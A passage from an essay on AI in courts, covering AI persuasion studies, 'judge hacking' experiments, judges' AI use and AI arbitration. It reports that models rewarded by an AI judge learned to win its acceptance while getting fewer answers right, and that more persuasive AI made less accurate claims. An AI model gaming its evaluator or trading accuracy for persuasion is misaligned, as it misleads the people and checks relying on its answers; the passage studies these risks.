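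More simply, courts can also use Rule 702 to exclude an analysis that nobody can check. Judges who applied the rule this strictly would exclude some sound analyses along with the bad ones. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to trust whichever side has the longer argument.

### Persuasion and judge hacking

An advocate may also win by being persuasive rather than right. "AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans" (Kobi Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that techniques that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. These results should seriously worry a litigant who faces an AI-assisted opponent without AI of their own. They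 are less worrying when both sides have AI, because a juror hears a reply, while someone talking to a canvasser usually doesn't.

A litigant could also train an AI to persuade a particular judge, or select arguments for that purpose. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a simple version of this by training small AI models on school math problems and rewarding them when an AI judge accepted their answers. With one judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. In one answer that even a better judge accepted, every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

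Better judges were less badly fooled in these experiments, but Wang's data cannot separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of the gap between judge and model. Better training and tools would give lasting protection if the judge's own ability is what matters, but if the gap matters, judges would have to improve as fast as the litigants' AI. The experiments also had no opponent to point out the bad addition, so they probably overstate the danger in a courtroom with two capable sides.

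Lawyers have begun to use AI to predict how judges will respond. Ho and Martin report that Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, used it to prepare for a Supreme Court argument. He said it predicted one of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's questions "almost verbatim". This is ordinary preparation, but a firm could use the same method to choose among drafts of a brief.

### AI for judges and arbitrators

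Some judges use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of them had used AI in their work, but only 22 percent used it at least weekly. About a fifth prohibited it in their chambers, and 46 percent said their court had offered no training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the true rate of use could be lower.

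AI can save judges a lot of research. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer included a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads the president could not freely dismiss. Ho and Martin had a Stanford research tool try to compile the same list. In less than an hour, it found 93 percent of the offices on his list, plus at least eight more that plausibly belonged there. With such a tool, a judge could check a party's claim about the law without relying on the other side.

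The tools are less good at noticing what both sides have left out. Judges often use their questions to probe what the parties have avoided, but when Ho and Martin asked a model to write questions for an appeal, it divided them among the issues in about the same proportions as the briefs did. When Ho and Martin had a model answer a judge's questions, it also accepted a false description of an earlier case and reasoned from it. If the judge and both parties use similar models, all three may make the same mistake, and none will have a reason to object.

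Some people would let AI decide cases. Curl and colleagues oppose this in public courts, partly because the Constitution probably requires human federal judges, but they see advantages in AI arbitration if both sides freely choose it. They argue that it would relieve busy courts and let researchers compare human and AI decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The software drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. Construction companies can often bargain as equals, so this is a sensible place to start. The case for AI arbitration is weaker for consumers, who often have to accept arbitration as part of a standard contract. The company that writes the contract might also choose the AI arbitrator, and could learn from thousands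 of decisions which arguments tend to win.

A documents-only procedure works only if the important documents are in the file. Giving both sides AI can largely make up for a lack of routine legal skill, and it can make up for a small budget when a court limits how much each side may submit. It cannot remove the advantage of an opponent who is richer in a complicated case or who holds the evidence.
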